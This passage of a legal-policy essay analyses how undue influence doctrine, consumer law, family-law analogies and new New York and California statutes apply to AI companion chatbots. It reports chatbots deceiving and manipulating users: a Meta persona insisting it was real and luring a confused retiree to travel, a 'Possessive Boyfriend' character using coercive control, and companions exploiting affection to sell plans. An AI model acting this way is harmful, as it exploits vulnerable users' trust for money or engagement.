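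She would have more trouble showing *apparent authority*. The statute's examples include relatives, care providers, health professionals and spiritual advisers, and her companion has never claimed to be any of these. Friends aren't listed, though the list is open-ended. A companion that had been acting as her grief counselor would be much closer to the examples.

The statute lists affection as a possible tactic, alongside intimidation and coercion, so a court wouldn't have to find that the companion frightened Ana. But she pays for a companion that is always affectionate, so its usual warmth can't make every sale improper. Impropriety depends on whether the companion used her affection for it to sell the plan. Telling her that a lifetime plan costs $300 is ordinary selling, even in a kind voice, but it is much harder to defend telling her that buying the plan would prove she wasn't going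 to leave.

The evidence on *fairness* is mixed. The sum isn't ruinous, and a long-term user would come out ahead. But she had never paid more than $20 at once, and courts can consider a departure from someone's earlier behavior. The later change of personality doesn't make the sale unfair unless the provider was already planning it when it sold her a lifetime of the old companion. Even a clearly unfair result doesn't establish undue influence without evidence on the other factors.

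On the facts given so far, Ana would probably lose. She would have a good case if the chat logs showed that she had described her distress and that the companion had then presented the plan as a way to stay together.

### A renewal, a bequest and intimate data

Suppose Ana had only renewed her subscription for another $20. Paying her usual price calls for no explanation, so she would have to prove actual influence. If the subscription renewed automatically, nobody persuaded her to renew. If she tried to cancel and the companion begged her to stay, she would have some evidence. Experiments have found that such pleas prolong conversations, but few people would go to court over $20.

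Suppose that Ana dies and leaves her house to the provider. A gift of this size calls for an explanation, especially if she had always meant the house for a niece. However, the Supreme Court of California has held that general influence over someone's life, "however strong and controlling", isn't enough to overturn a will. The pressure must have been directed at the making of the will. *Cal. Prob. Code § 86* (2013) applies the four-factor definition to wills but keeps these older rules.

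California courts can also presume undue influence over a will if someone in a confidential relationship with its maker actively took part in procuring it and benefited unduly. This could be a serious risk for providers, because people already ask chatbots to draft documents. If Ana asked her companion to help with her will and it suggested leaving something to the company that had "kept us together", her niece could argue that the provider had taken part. A provider could avoid most of this risk by refusing bequests from users, or by accepting them only if a lawyer had seen the user alone.

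Intimate data is different because Ana gives it away a little at a time. She accepted the terms of service on her first day, before the companion had any influence over her. Her intimate disclosures came later, in response to its questions, and no single one looks like a transaction. The doctrine of undue influence fits better if the companion asks for a new permission in month 14, such as access to her photographs, and says that sharing them would bring the two of them closer. A court might well decide that she hadn't freely consented.

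The provider can return $300, but it would be hard to restore her privacy because the provider can't make people forget what they have read. Browning describes an October 2024 hack of the companion platform Muah.ai, in which someone stole a huge database of users' conversations, many of them sexual.

Data protection law is better suited to this problem because regulators can act before anyone proves that a particular user gave in to pressure. In May 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million. According to Browning, the regulator found that Luka didn't clearly tell users in its privacy notices what it collected or why, and had too few safeguards for psychologically sensitive data. It also objected that Luka had no way to check users' ages.

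### Influence that nobody intended

Perhaps no employee decided to exploit Ana. The provider may have trained its model to sell subscriptions, and this training may have led the model to send affectionate messages because lonely people buy more after receiving them. The provider could say that undue influence requires one mind to dominate another. The chatbot is assumed to have no mind, and no employee has heard of Ana.

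The law's wording gives this defense some support. California's 1872 definition includes using someone's confidence "for the purpose of obtaining an unfair advantage", and a company may not have had that purpose. The opinion in *Odorizzi* also refers to the supremacy of one mind over another.

But *Allcard* suggests that bad intentions aren't always necessary. The judges didn't think Miss Skinner was dishonest or wanted the money for herself, and she spent much of it on the sisterhood's charitable work. They still thought the gifts were open to challenge, because the vows and rules had left Miss Allcard unable to make a free choice. Lord Justice Cotton explained that in cases of presumed influence, courts act on public policy and don't need to find that the recipient did anything wrong.

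This is also less harsh than it may sound, because a provider that has to cancel a sale gives up only what it gained. It is reasonable to require proof of fault before a company has to pay damages, but there is less reason to require it before the company has to return money it received through influence that would have been wrong to use deliberately.

The provider also can't easily blame the software as if it were an outsider. In *Russo v. Miller*, the buyers used other people to persuade the seller without telling her that these people worked for them, and the buyers still lost the land. A chatbot isn't a person, so it isn't legally an agent in that sense, but this makes the provider's position worse because it can't accuse a separate person of exceeding instructions when dealing with Ana.

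Asking what a provider should have known is a more practical test than asking what it intended. California already uses this test for financial abuse of older people. According to the Dolan Law Firm, a claim can be brought against any "person or entity" that obtains an elder's property by undue influence when it knew or should have known that its conduct was likely to be harmful. A provider can compare the messages its companion sends to distressed users and to others, and how much each group then spends. If the distressed group spends far more after affectionate sales messages, the provider should know that those messages are likely to be harmful.

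### Advertising inside the conversation

Companies have always used emotion to sell things. A perfume advertisement may suggest that the buyer will be loved, and no court will order a refund if that doesn't happen. But a billboard can't be adapted to a particular widow's bad evening, and she has no reason to assume that it was made for her benefit. Personalized advertising on social media can make use of her mood but usually still looks like advertising, whereas a companion chatbot's recommendation may not.

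In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, the legal scholar Mauricio Figueroa argues that this difference should matter more than whether an advertisement is accurate. He starts from Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that each social setting has its own expectations about who may use information and for what purpose. A user confiding in a companion expects concern or reassurance. If she mentions feeling insecure about her looks and the companion kindly recommends a sponsored beauty product, she will probably take it as advice. Figueroa thinks the harm extends beyond the purchase to the whole conversation, because she can no longer tell which remarks are meant to sell her something.

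Figueroa discusses a test of Replika by another scholar, Claire Boine, who had chosen the app's "friend" setting. Three minutes after she downloaded the app, and after only sixteen messages, the companion sent a message saying it missed her and asking if it could send a selfie. The app then displayed a blurred, suggestive picture that she would have to subscribe to see clearly.

Undue influence wouldn't help in a case like this, since nobody comes to trust a companion in sixteen messages and a subscription is an ordinary purchase. Consumer law may help, because regulators can judge a sales practice by its likely effect on customers in general. Figueroa relies on the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which treats hiding a message's commercial purpose as misleading if doing so is likely to make the average consumer buy something she otherwise wouldn't have.

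American law has addressed similar concerns about whether people can recognize that someone is selling to them. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (2010) restricts sales in which a customer finishes buying something, such as a plane ticket, and then sees an offer from a different company that looks like part of the same checkout. In 1997, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) objected to the cartoon character Joe Camel, which Figueroa describes as cigarette advertising disguised as children's entertainment.

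Figueroa wants lawmakers to ban advertising from companions' dialogue and to forbid attributing it to their personas. This goes further than requiring labels, and the case for it is weaker. If Ana asks her companion to suggest a cruise and it tells her that a cruise line paid for the answer, she can discount the advice. But a label would do less for someone who is upset and hasn't asked for suggestions. Banning unprompted advertising in the companion's voice, and requiring clear labels when the user asks for a recommendation, would deal with most of the problem and leave adults some choice.

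These conversations are also hard to describe as non-commercial, because Ana pays for hers every month. Figueroa's argument is most convincing about sales Ana hasn't agreed to, such as a third party's products. It is less clear that the provider must never mention its own plans in the chat, though the lifetime plan shows why it should be careful when it does.

In spring 2026, Figueroa wrote that companion apps hadn't yet fully adopted this kind of advertising, but that OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. The losses would mostly be small and gradual, although Figueroa mentions a man who spent $10,000 on in-app purchases for a virtual girlfriend.

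If an advertiser makes a large sale this way, the buyer may also have a claim against the advertiser. Open Casebook's *Defenses Against Contractual Liability* reprints the Restatement's rule on duress, which lets a victim cancel a contract even if an outsider made the threat. An exception protects a seller that acted in good faith, had no reason to know about the threat, and gave something of value or relied on the deal. Section 177 has a parallel rule for undue influence. A cruise line that pays to have companion chatbots recommend its cruises to lonely users, in the companions' own voices, would struggle to claim that it had no reason to know of any undue influence.

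English banks face a comparable problem when a wife guarantees her husband's debts, because the bank benefits from any pressure he applies. The bank must take steps to make sure she understands the risk. *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025) includes the UK Supreme Court's June 2025 decision in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank*, which extended this protection to some joint loans used partly to pay one borrower's debts. The principle that a business should check a deal when it can see the risk of pressure would also suit advertisers.

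### What cancelling a purchase leaves out

If Ana wins, a court will try to put both sides back where they were before the sale, so she would get her money back, probably less the value of what she had used. If she cancelled after four months and the court valued each month at the usual $20, she would receive $220. After 15 months there would be nothing left to refund. She also has to act reasonably quickly. Miss Allcard lost because she waited about six years after leaving the sisterhood to ask for her property back.

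This remedy respects Ana's choices because the contract stands unless she asks to cancel it. But the people most attached to their companions are the least likely to ask. Ana might also reasonably fear losing the companion if she sued the provider.

Cancellation doesn't compensate her for distress or give her back any of the 850 hours. A court would have no good way to decide whether those hours were well spent. If the companion kept her talking when she wanted to sleep or see a friend, that was a real loss, but the provider gained only her attention, which it can't return. She would need a different claim to recover for a psychological injury.

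The death of Thongbue Wongbandue shows how serious a chatbot's influence can be even when nobody buys anything. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) reports that Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, had never fully recovered his concentration after a stroke and had begun having bouts of confusion. On Facebook Messenger, he began messaging "Big sis Billie", a character created by Meta, and told it about his stroke and his confusion. The chatbot professed romantic feelings for him, proposed meeting in person, and insisted it was real when he repeatedly asked. It gave him an address in New York and a door code.

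Their whole exchange ran to about a thousand words. A notice at the top stated that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed the notice off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared under the character's name, near a blue check mark like those Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic. On March 25, 2025, Wongbandue hurried out after dark to catch a train, fell near a parking lot and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

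Several of California's factors for undue influence fit his case. He was ill and confused, he had told the chatbot so, and it used affection to get him to travel. The statute's definition covers persuading someone to "act", without mentioning a purchase. But the elder-abuse claim that uses this definition concerns taking property, which Meta did not do, and there was no contract for a court to cancel.

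Independent advice didn't help him either. His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of going, his wife hid his phone, and his son called the police, who said they couldn't stop him. His family didn't know that his friend was a chatbot until they read the messages the next day, so nobody could tell him, and knowing might have changed his mind.

A claim over his death would have to rest on negligence or deception. His family could point to Meta's internal standards, which Horwitz reports did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing meetings. Meta could argue that a fall on the way to a train was an ordinary accident, but getting hurt on the way is the danger of inviting a confused man to travel alone at night.

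## What family law teaches about regulating companions

Wongbandue's relatives could go to court only after he had died. Family law often acts sooner, because it assumes that the people closest to us can do us the most harm. For example, states license foster parents before a child arrives.

Clare Huntington, in *AI Companions and Family Law*, proposes that lawmakers learn from this body of law when they regulate companion chatbots. The argument in this draft, which dates from about early 2025, has three steps:

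1. People have a deep need to attach to others, and attachment makes them vulnerable.
2. The state already encourages good relationships and intervenes in abusive ones, because both affect society as well as the people in them.
3. Users experience their relationships with companions as real and can gain or lose from them in similar ways, so the state has the same two interests there.

No step requires the chatbot to have a mind. Huntington accepts that its love is an illusion and starts from what the user experiences.

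Ana couldn't take her provider to family court on this basis, because Huntington offers analogies for lawmakers and expressly rejects a family-law claim over companions. A state interest also doesn't create a duty by itself. For example, the state's interest in people eating well doesn't alone give anyone a claim against a bakery. But a state interest does give legislatures a reason to create duties. Huntington thinks it should also inform ordinary lawsuits, since a court that understood attachment would see that dependence on a companion is highly predictable.

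The Minnesota Law Review published a version of the article in 2025, and The Regulatory Review's summary makes broadly the same argument. The draft's claim that policymakers are ignoring companions is no longer true. The draft also suggests that the law should "arguably" treat a companion as a person because the user sees it as one. Huntington resists treating chatbots as people in an interview after publication, Columbia Law School's *Professor Clare Huntington ’96 on AI Companions*, and says that users are really in a relationship with a tech company. This later view is better, as the draft's own example of restraining orders against chatbots shows. The draft mentions these orders as one possible result of treating chatbots as people, but an order against Ana's companion would be useless unless it bound the provider.

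### Attachment and the state's interest in it

The psychologist Harry Harlow raised baby rhesus monkeys with two substitute mothers, one of bare wire and one with a soft terry-cloth cover. Some got their milk from the wire mother and others from the cloth one, but both groups preferred the cloth mother. They clung to it for up to fifteen hours a day and went to it when frightened. Harlow's result suggested that comfort mattered more than food in forming the bond, whereas researchers had believed that infants bond with whoever feeds them.

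John Bowlby, a British psychiatrist, developed the idea into attachment theory. Children try to stay close to a caregiver, protest at separation and return when they are in danger. Bowlby thought the need for this closeness lasts for life and is as important to survival as food. Frightened adults also turn to partners, relatives or close friends.

The monkeys became attached to the cloth mother even though it felt nothing. They grew into listless adolescents and later abused their own young, so the attachment evidently hadn't given them everything they needed. But Harlow later found that monkeys with cloth mothers did much better if they could play with other young monkeys. If people are at all similar, how attached Ana is to her companion matters less than whether she still sees anyone else.

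The state encourages human attachment in many ways. It gives spouses and parents a legal status with rights attached, makes it hard for outsiders to come between parents and children, and offers tax credits for raising a family. It also tries to prevent abuse, partly because abuse costs the public money. Huntington cites an estimate that partner violence costs $3.6 trillion over the lifetimes of American adults, of which the government pays 37 percent.

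The third step, from human relationships to chatbots, is the least secure. Attachment does make some harms worse, since an insult from a partner hurts more than the same insult from a stranger. But the case for encouraging human relationships rests on extensive research about their benefits, and there is no comparable research on companions. Huntington therefore argues that the state has a reason to promote companions if they relieve loneliness and to act against them if they increase it. New York already promotes them through its Office for the Aging, which gives older people a companion device called ElliQ, with a $700,000 line in the state budget. The month-long trials found average effects close to zero, so they don't settle whether New York is right.

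### Power and the choice not to intervene

*Coercive control* is a pattern of domestic abuse in which one partner dominates the other through means such as isolation and constant monitoring. Isolation makes it harder for the victim to leave and for anyone else to notice the abuse. Family law is meant to correct such imbalances of power, even when there is no violence. For example, spousal support after a divorce helps a partner who gave up earnings to look after the children.

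Huntington sees a similar imbalance between users and providers. A company designs its companion to encourage attachment, then uses that attachment to get people to spend more time with the companion and reveal more about themselves. Huntington therefore argues, as quoted in Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, that "when you build for trust, you inherit duties of care."

Huntington uses an argument that the legal scholar Frances Olsen made about families in 1985 to answer the objection that the state should stay out of private relationships. Olsen argued that declining to intervene is itself a political choice, because it leaves power with whoever already has it. The state is also already involved in Ana's relationship with her provider, since its courts would enforce the terms of service she accepted and protect the provider's ownership of the software.

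Olsen's argument shows that leaving companions unregulated isn't neutral, since most gaps in the law favor someone, just as most laws do. But it doesn't show that any particular rule would be an improvement. A badly written rule could leave Ana with a worse companion and no more power than before.

The comparison with coercive control also obscures the difference between two kinds of power. A chatbot character may act jealous or demanding, while the provider controls the character, the price and the data. Even a user with a kind companion can be vulnerable to the provider's decisions. Nothing suggests that Ana's companion has tried to isolate her from other people, so any imbalance of power in her case is with the provider.

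Telling users that they are talking to AI does little about this. In a study by Columbia business professor Sandra Matz, messages persuaded people just as well when they knew AI had written them. *The Law of Attachment* suggests that regulators instead ask whether users can detach and whether the design lets them leave. De Freitas and colleagues' goodbye test already measures part of that.

### Emotional abuse

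Character.AI has hosted a user-created companion called "Possessive Boyfriend". It tried to limit the user's contact with other people, kept checking where they were and expressed intense jealousy. In the interview with Columbia Law School, Huntington says its behavior matches the National Domestic Violence Hotline's list of warning signs "one for one". The company has since restricted minors' access to it.

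A law against this kind of character would go further than much of the law on human partners. Every state recognizes physical and sexual abuse, but only a minority, about a third in a 2009 count, explicitly cover emotional abuse. Victims often describe emotional abuse as worse than the violence, and legal recognition would help some of them get counseling, a shelter bed or immigration relief. It would also express public disapproval and might deter some abusers. The main worries about recognizing emotional abuse in law are practical, and some apply to chatbots better than others.

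| Worry | Between two people | Between a user and a companion |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Hard to define outside extreme cases | Just as hard |
| Free speech | The law must respect the First Amendment | The same, plus a dispute over whether a chatbot's output is speech |
| Over-policing | Likely to fall on low-income families of color | Smaller, because the rules would bind companies |
| Proof | Abuse often happens in private and leaves no record | Easier, because companies appear to keep the conversations |

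Huntington is right that the last two worries shrink, although relying on stored conversations requires someone to store them. Some of the benefits shrink too, since a shelter bed doesn't help someone whose abuser is an app. Deterrence might work better than it does with people, because a company can test its product and change it for everyone.

A post from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) takes a harder line than Huntington, arguing that developers whose AI emotionally manipulates someone should face the same consequences as a human emotional abuser. This would give adults very little protection in many American states. It would give them more in England, where controlling or coercive behavior toward a partner or relative has been a crime since 2015.

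Adults may also want a jealous character, as readers of romance novels sometimes do. A sensible rule for adults would target behavior that the user didn't ask for and that makes it harder to leave. It would probably cover the Character.AI character that threatened suicide during a breakup. Ana's companion telling her it would miss her is far from abusive.

### Therapists, licenses and privacy

The state requires a license from a stranger who charges Ana for grief therapy, but not from a friend who gives her advice about her grief. Huntington would apply the same distinction to chatbots. Companies that market a companion as therapy would have to show evidence that it works and keep it from engaging in romantic or sexual conversation, since human therapists may not mix romance or sex with treatment.

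Most lawyers would call this health law, not family law, but the lesson is sound either way. A one-time license might not be enough, because updates can change a chatbot's answers and would need approval too. The National Eating Disorders Association built a chatbot called Tessa that could give only answers an expert had approved. After the developer upgraded it, Tessa began giving unapproved answers and advised someone with disordered eating to cut calories and lose one to two pounds a week.

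Other scholars would regulate different parties. According to The Regulatory Review, Carolyn Wheeler proposes that the Food and Drug Administration approve therapy chatbots as medical devices, and Chinmayi Sharma proposes licensing the engineers who build AI.

Ana's companion falls between the friend and the therapist, because her provider charges her but claims no expertise. As with fiduciary duties, if a rule depended on marketing, the provider could escape it by marketing the companion as a friend. Huntington's test for a license is whether an exchange is both commercial and professional. Ana's conversations are clearly commercial, which is a reason to regulate the sales offers even if no license is required.

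Huntington cites a Mozilla review which found that almost all the romantic companion apps it covered sold user data, shared it for advertising or didn't explain clearly enough what they did with it. Family law adds a concern about government access, because a companion in a child's bedroom may record the whole household and child welfare agencies could ask for the recordings.

Thakker (2025), a law student, suggests borrowing a rule from marriage. Courts generally can't force people to reveal what their spouse told them in confidence, and Thakker asks why users who confide in a companion in the same way shouldn't be able to choose similar protection. That could keep Ana's conversations from prosecutors and opponents in a lawsuit, but it wouldn't stop the provider from using them to sell her things.

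### Why adults and minors get different rules

Family law protects children more strictly than adults because children are more vulnerable and adults have a stronger claim to run their own lives. Huntington applies this distinction to dependence on companions. For adults, a warning label and a message about crisis services may be enough. For minors, regulators could go as far as setting a minimum age or requiring designs that seem less human, such as ones without the word "I" and the moving dots that suggest someone is typing. Several states have begun to pass rules for minors.

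Family law also gives adults more say in their own protection than it gives children. The legal test for removing a child from a dangerous home doesn't include the child's wishes, but an adult victim of domestic violence can generally choose whether to seek a civil protection order and when to end it. Rules for companion chatbots could give adult users similar choices. Ana could have a right to turn off sales offers in the chat, or to stop the companion from messaging her first, without anyone deciding for her that two hours a day is too much. As with undue influence, the most attached users might never use these rights.

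Parents can't do all of this for their children. Many children understand the technology better than their parents do, and no parent can find out alone whether a mental health app is safe. Huntington would still leave parents a lot of discretion over access while the evidence remains limited.

Huntington (2026) also argues that starting with children makes political sense because lawmakers from different parties have a record of uniting on family law, especially when the aim is to protect children. That is probably true, but starting with children means that someone like Ana has to wait.

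### What companions change within family law

Huntington (2026), in *The Impact of AI Companions on Family Law*, considers whether therapy chatbots should have to report child abuse, as every state requires human mental health professionals to do, among other questions that companions raise for family law. In 2018, the BBC, posing as a 12-year-old girl, told the therapy chatbot Woebot that someone was forcing her to have sex. Woebot said it was sorry and that this "shows me how much you care about connection". Another chatbot, Wysa, which Britain's National Health Service had recommended for children, also failed to respond appropriately. Woebot later restricted its service to adults.

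A reporting duty makes most sense for a chatbot that a company markets as therapy for children, particularly if a public health service recommends it. Extending the duty to every companion a teenager might use makes less sense because many reports would be false alarms, as with outside alerts about suicide, and each false alarm could send an investigator to a family's home.

Parents must give young children a minimum degree of care, and courts may also have to decide whether leaving a toddler for hours under the supervision of a camera-equipped companion meets that standard. If a court called this neglect, the parent would be responsible, even if the provider had advertised the companion as a babysitter. In such a case, family law could distract from what the provider owes.

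Nursing homes raise a similar problem because they may start to rely on chatbots to keep residents company, and regulators will have to interpret federal and state minimum standards of care. A companion might be better than no company, but a home could also use one to justify employing fewer people. Huntington worries that wealthier families will keep human therapists and teachers while poorer families get software.

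Huntington also asks whether people could name a companion as their health care proxy, the person who makes medical decisions for them if they can't. Colorado already lets adults designate another person to make such decisions, and Huntington suggests that a state could add AI as an option. Ana has no husband to decide for her, and after 850 hours her companion may hold the best record of what she would want. But a provider that can change the companion's personality overnight could also change its answer. It would be safer to let her doctors and relatives consult the record and leave the decision to a person.

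Companions have also begun to appear in divorces. Ayrin, a married woman who created a boyfriend called Leo with ChatGPT, paid $200 a month for the top subscription and hid it from her husband because they could hardly afford it. In Stetson University's *Alumna Rebecca Palmer On Chatbot Romances & Family Law*, the lawyer Rebecca Palmer says courts may treat excessive spending on a companion as "marital waste", meaning that one spouse squandered shared money. She adds that no specific legislation deals with AI infidelity.

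Futurism reports that a California divorce lawyer expects a boom in filings as more people fall for chatbots. It also cites Divorce-Online data suggesting that attachment to a chatbot has become a more common factor in British divorces. Both the lawyer and Divorce-Online profit from divorces, so this is weak evidence. LiveLaw's *In Custody Case Before Gujarat High Court Mother Alleges Father's Excessive ChatGPT* (2026) describes a more ordinary complaint, in which a mother alleged that her husband's heavy reliance on ChatGPT had contributed to their marital problems. The court left their daughter in her custody.

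The Miami Herald describes people who have held wedding ceremonies with chatbots. These ceremonies create no legal marriage, so they give neither the chatbot nor its provider a spouse's duties. The divorce disputes concern what spouses owe each other, and a provider could profit from an affair with its chatbot without being a party to the case.

### How well the comparison fits

Family law mostly ignores friendship, and Ana's companion is more like a friend than a husband. Huntington replies that the comparison was never meant to be exact and that family law has expanded before. Domestic violence laws once protected only spouses and now also cover people who are dating or living together. This is a fair answer for chatbot boyfriends but a weaker one for Ana, because the law expanded to relationships that resembled marriage and still left friends out. A better answer is that the state can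 leave unpaid friendship alone and still regulate a company that sells friendship, which follows from Huntington's own distinction between a friend and a therapist.

A more serious objection is that state intervention has hurt many of the families it claimed to protect. Child welfare agencies have too often taken children from poor families unnecessarily, and Black and Native American children are overrepresented in foster care. By one estimate the draft cites, 53 percent of Black children go through a child welfare investigation at some point, compared with 37.5 percent of all children. Huntington replies that rules for companions would constrain companies, not families. That is true of rules about design, advertising and sales, but the consequences of rules about mandatory reporting, neglect or recordings from the home would again fall on families. Huntington acknowledges the danger of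 surveillance.

The comparison is weakest where family duties depend on both parties being people. Spouses must support each other, but Ana has no such duty to her provider, which she pays $20 a month. Parents and guardians must be loyal to those in their care, but the law also lets them make decisions for those people, and a software company should not have that authority over a 58-year-old widow. Huntington admits that most providers aim to make money and calls this "all the more reason for guardrails". The profit motive is a good reason to regulate providers, but it doesn't explain why the rules should come from family law.

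The comparison with family law holds only for strangers who are paid to provide care. The state expects more of daycare centers, nursing homes and therapists than of an appliance manufacturer because their customers depend on them. This duty doesn't require them to love their customers. If a nursing home sent a resident's favorite aide to sell her an upgrade while she was crying, we would expect an inspector to object, even if the resident could afford it and signed the form herself.

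## What legislatures have required and proposed

From July 2027, independent auditors in California will check how companies protect children who use companion chatbots. The first American laws on these chatbots, which New York and California enacted in 2025, require much less, but they cover adults as well as children.

### The two laws of 2025

New York acted first, in May 2025. Under the State of New York's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), an AI companion is a system designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship by doing three things:

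- remembering earlier conversations and preferences, to personalize the exchange and keep it going
- asking emotional questions that the user didn't prompt
- sustaining a dialogue about matters personal to the user

The definition joins its criteria with "and", so a chatbot that never asks an unprompted question about feelings may fall outside the law, however attached its users are. The definition also excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so the provider of a general assistant could plausibly argue that its product is exempt.

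The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The law exempts customer service bots, game characters that can only discuss the game, and simple voice assistants. In *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. Leo, the boyfriend Ayrin made out of ChatGPT, is therefore more likely to count as a companion chatbot in California than in New York.

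Neither definition requires the user to feel attached to the chatbot. As in Judge Conway's ruling, the duty comes from offering a certain kind of product, and the provider owes it from the first conversation.

| | New York (2025) | California, SB 243 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that it isn't human | To everyone, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and every three hours in a long one | To anyone, if a reasonable person would be misled |
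| Talk of suicide or self-harm | Reasonable efforts to detect and address it, including referral to a crisis service | A published protocol for preventing harmful replies, including referral to a crisis service |
| Extra duties toward known minors | None | AI disclosure, a break reminder every three hours, measures against sexual material |
| Reporting | None | Yearly figures to the state from July 2027 |
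| Who can sue under the statute | The attorney general | Anyone the violation injures |
| What they can get | A court order and up to $15,000 a day | A court order, legal fees, and actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

In New York, Ana can't sue under the companion law, and any fine goes into a suicide prevention fund. If a court treated a missing protocol as one continuing violation, a provider would pay at most about $5.5 million a year, regardless of how many users it had. In California she could sue, but only over an injury, and a missing disclosure wouldn't have injured her because she always knew she was talking to a chatbot.

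The disclosure rules do little for her, because people become attached to chatbots they know are software. A New York provider would have to tell her once a day that her companion isn't human, about 425 times in 14 months. Disclosure could help someone who is confused, as Thongbue Wongbandue was, though a notice at the top of his chat wasn't enough.

The suicide rules are more useful. On the night Ana says she wants to die, the bland reply would probably violate both statutes and the helpful reply would satisfy them. Neither statute requires the provider to alert anyone else. The resulting duty is close to the limited one that Justice Kaufman wanted to impose on the pastors in *Nally*, and the legislatures created it without having to decide whether a special relationship existed. But both laws mainly regulate the provider's protocol, so a provider whose good protocol failed once might not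 have violated either.

California's yearly figures will be hard to interpret. Providers must report how many crisis referrals they made, which depends roughly on

R = N × s × d,

where N is the number of users, s is the share who express suicidal thoughts, and d is the share of those whom the software detects. If R doubles, the provider may have gained users, its users may be in more distress, or its software may have improved. The law requires only R and a description of the protocols. Regulators would need N and an independent estimate of d to tell a careful provider from a negligent one.

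California's statute also states that its duties add to those under other laws, so a provider that complies with every section can still face a negligence claim.

### About a hundred bills

Legislators in more than 30 states introduced almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July, according to JCOTS. Ten of the bills that passed include provisions for minors.

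States have focused on minors partly for political reasons. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety. JCOTS reports that several states concentrated on minors because of this exception. It found documented emotional harm in both minors and adults, and it notes that scientific evidence about minors is limited.

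After studying two chatbot bills from the 2026 session, JCOTS recommends that Virginia reintroduce legislation. It recommends that the state reduce extreme harms for users of all ages, regulate design features more than content, let people choose their own settings, and review the law's effects afterward. The review is sensible because almost nobody has tested whether these rules work.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warns that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children. Ambrose criticizes legislators for copying age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans from social media policy. He would rather they required transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

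McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports for NPR that technology companies are lobbying for safety rules worded to exempt some key products. The wording could matter because, as the two definitions from 2025 show, a few words about how a company markets its chatbot may decide whether the law covers it.

### Adam's Law in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. It is named for Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. The bill had passed the state Senate 39–0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). In October 2025, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the bots wouldn't talk about sex or encourage self-harm. He feared it might amount to a total ban for minors, Newsday reported.

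Adam's Law replaces SB 243's rules for minors. From July 2027, according to Eichen and Leong, a company that lets children use a companion chatbot must:

- assess the risk of specific harms to children, including severe psychological harm, before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot
- publish a child safety policy
- submit to independent audits
- respond to a credible and imminent threat of suicide by notifying a linked parent or giving the child a direct way to reach a crisis line
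- turn off long-term memory and push notifications by default

The last item concerns the relationship most directly, since memory and unprompted messages help make a chatbot seem like a companion. Evidence on whether memory deepens attachment is mixed. A default setting is a reasonable response to that uncertainty because it is easy to change.

Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that the law also limits how long minors can talk to a chatbot, and that OpenAI supported it. Kandi Parsons, a lawyer at ZwillGen, gives a plausible reason for that support in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children's Online Safety Bills Into Law* (Hutchinson, 2026). Safety controls cost money, and companies that pay for them generally want their competitors to have to do the same.

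The law is meant to protect children, but it would also affect adults, because a provider must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors. If an adult uses an app, the phone's operating system can pass on her age bracket. If she uses a web browser, she may have to submit to a facial age estimate or show identification, because California's proposed regulations don't accept a user's own statement of age. She might therefore have to prove that she is an adult before her companion can remember personal details such as her late husband's name.

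Public prosecutors, children who suffer actual harm, and those children's parents can enforce the law. But the legislature removed the broadest obligation before passing it. Official summaries collected by CalMatters (2026) show that earlier drafts would have required operators to ensure that a companion didn't pose "an unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor" and would have let injured children seek punitive damages. The summary of the final law mentions neither provision. The law still requires risk assessments and audits, but the auditor reports on whether the company has set up and followed practices that comply with the law, which is a narrower question than whether the chatbot is reasonably safe.

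### New York's twelve banned features

New York's second law regulates what a chatbot may say much more extensively than its first. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). It applies to any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in ordinary language, so labeling a general assistant a productivity tool doesn't exempt it unless it can't talk about anything else.

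The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not provide to minors. Several of them describe a relationship. The chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is human, alive or feeling human emotions
- state or imply that it has a personal relationship with the user
- present anything as its own opinion, or make emotional appeals
- flatter the user
- ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions
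- use personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help

Others concern sexual content, the promotion of self-harm, and outputs that put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails. The attorney general can add any other feature that simulates companionship.

Under the statute, the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages and refunds. A court can also make a company hand over its profits and destroy unlawfully obtained data, along with any algorithm trained on it. Fiduciary law can also strip a disloyal fiduciary of profits, but here the state doesn't have to prove that the company was a fiduciary. The statute also voids contract terms that waive liability, as Marks proposed for fiduciary duties.

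Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called the bill the strongest children's AI safety bill in the country. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, and that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

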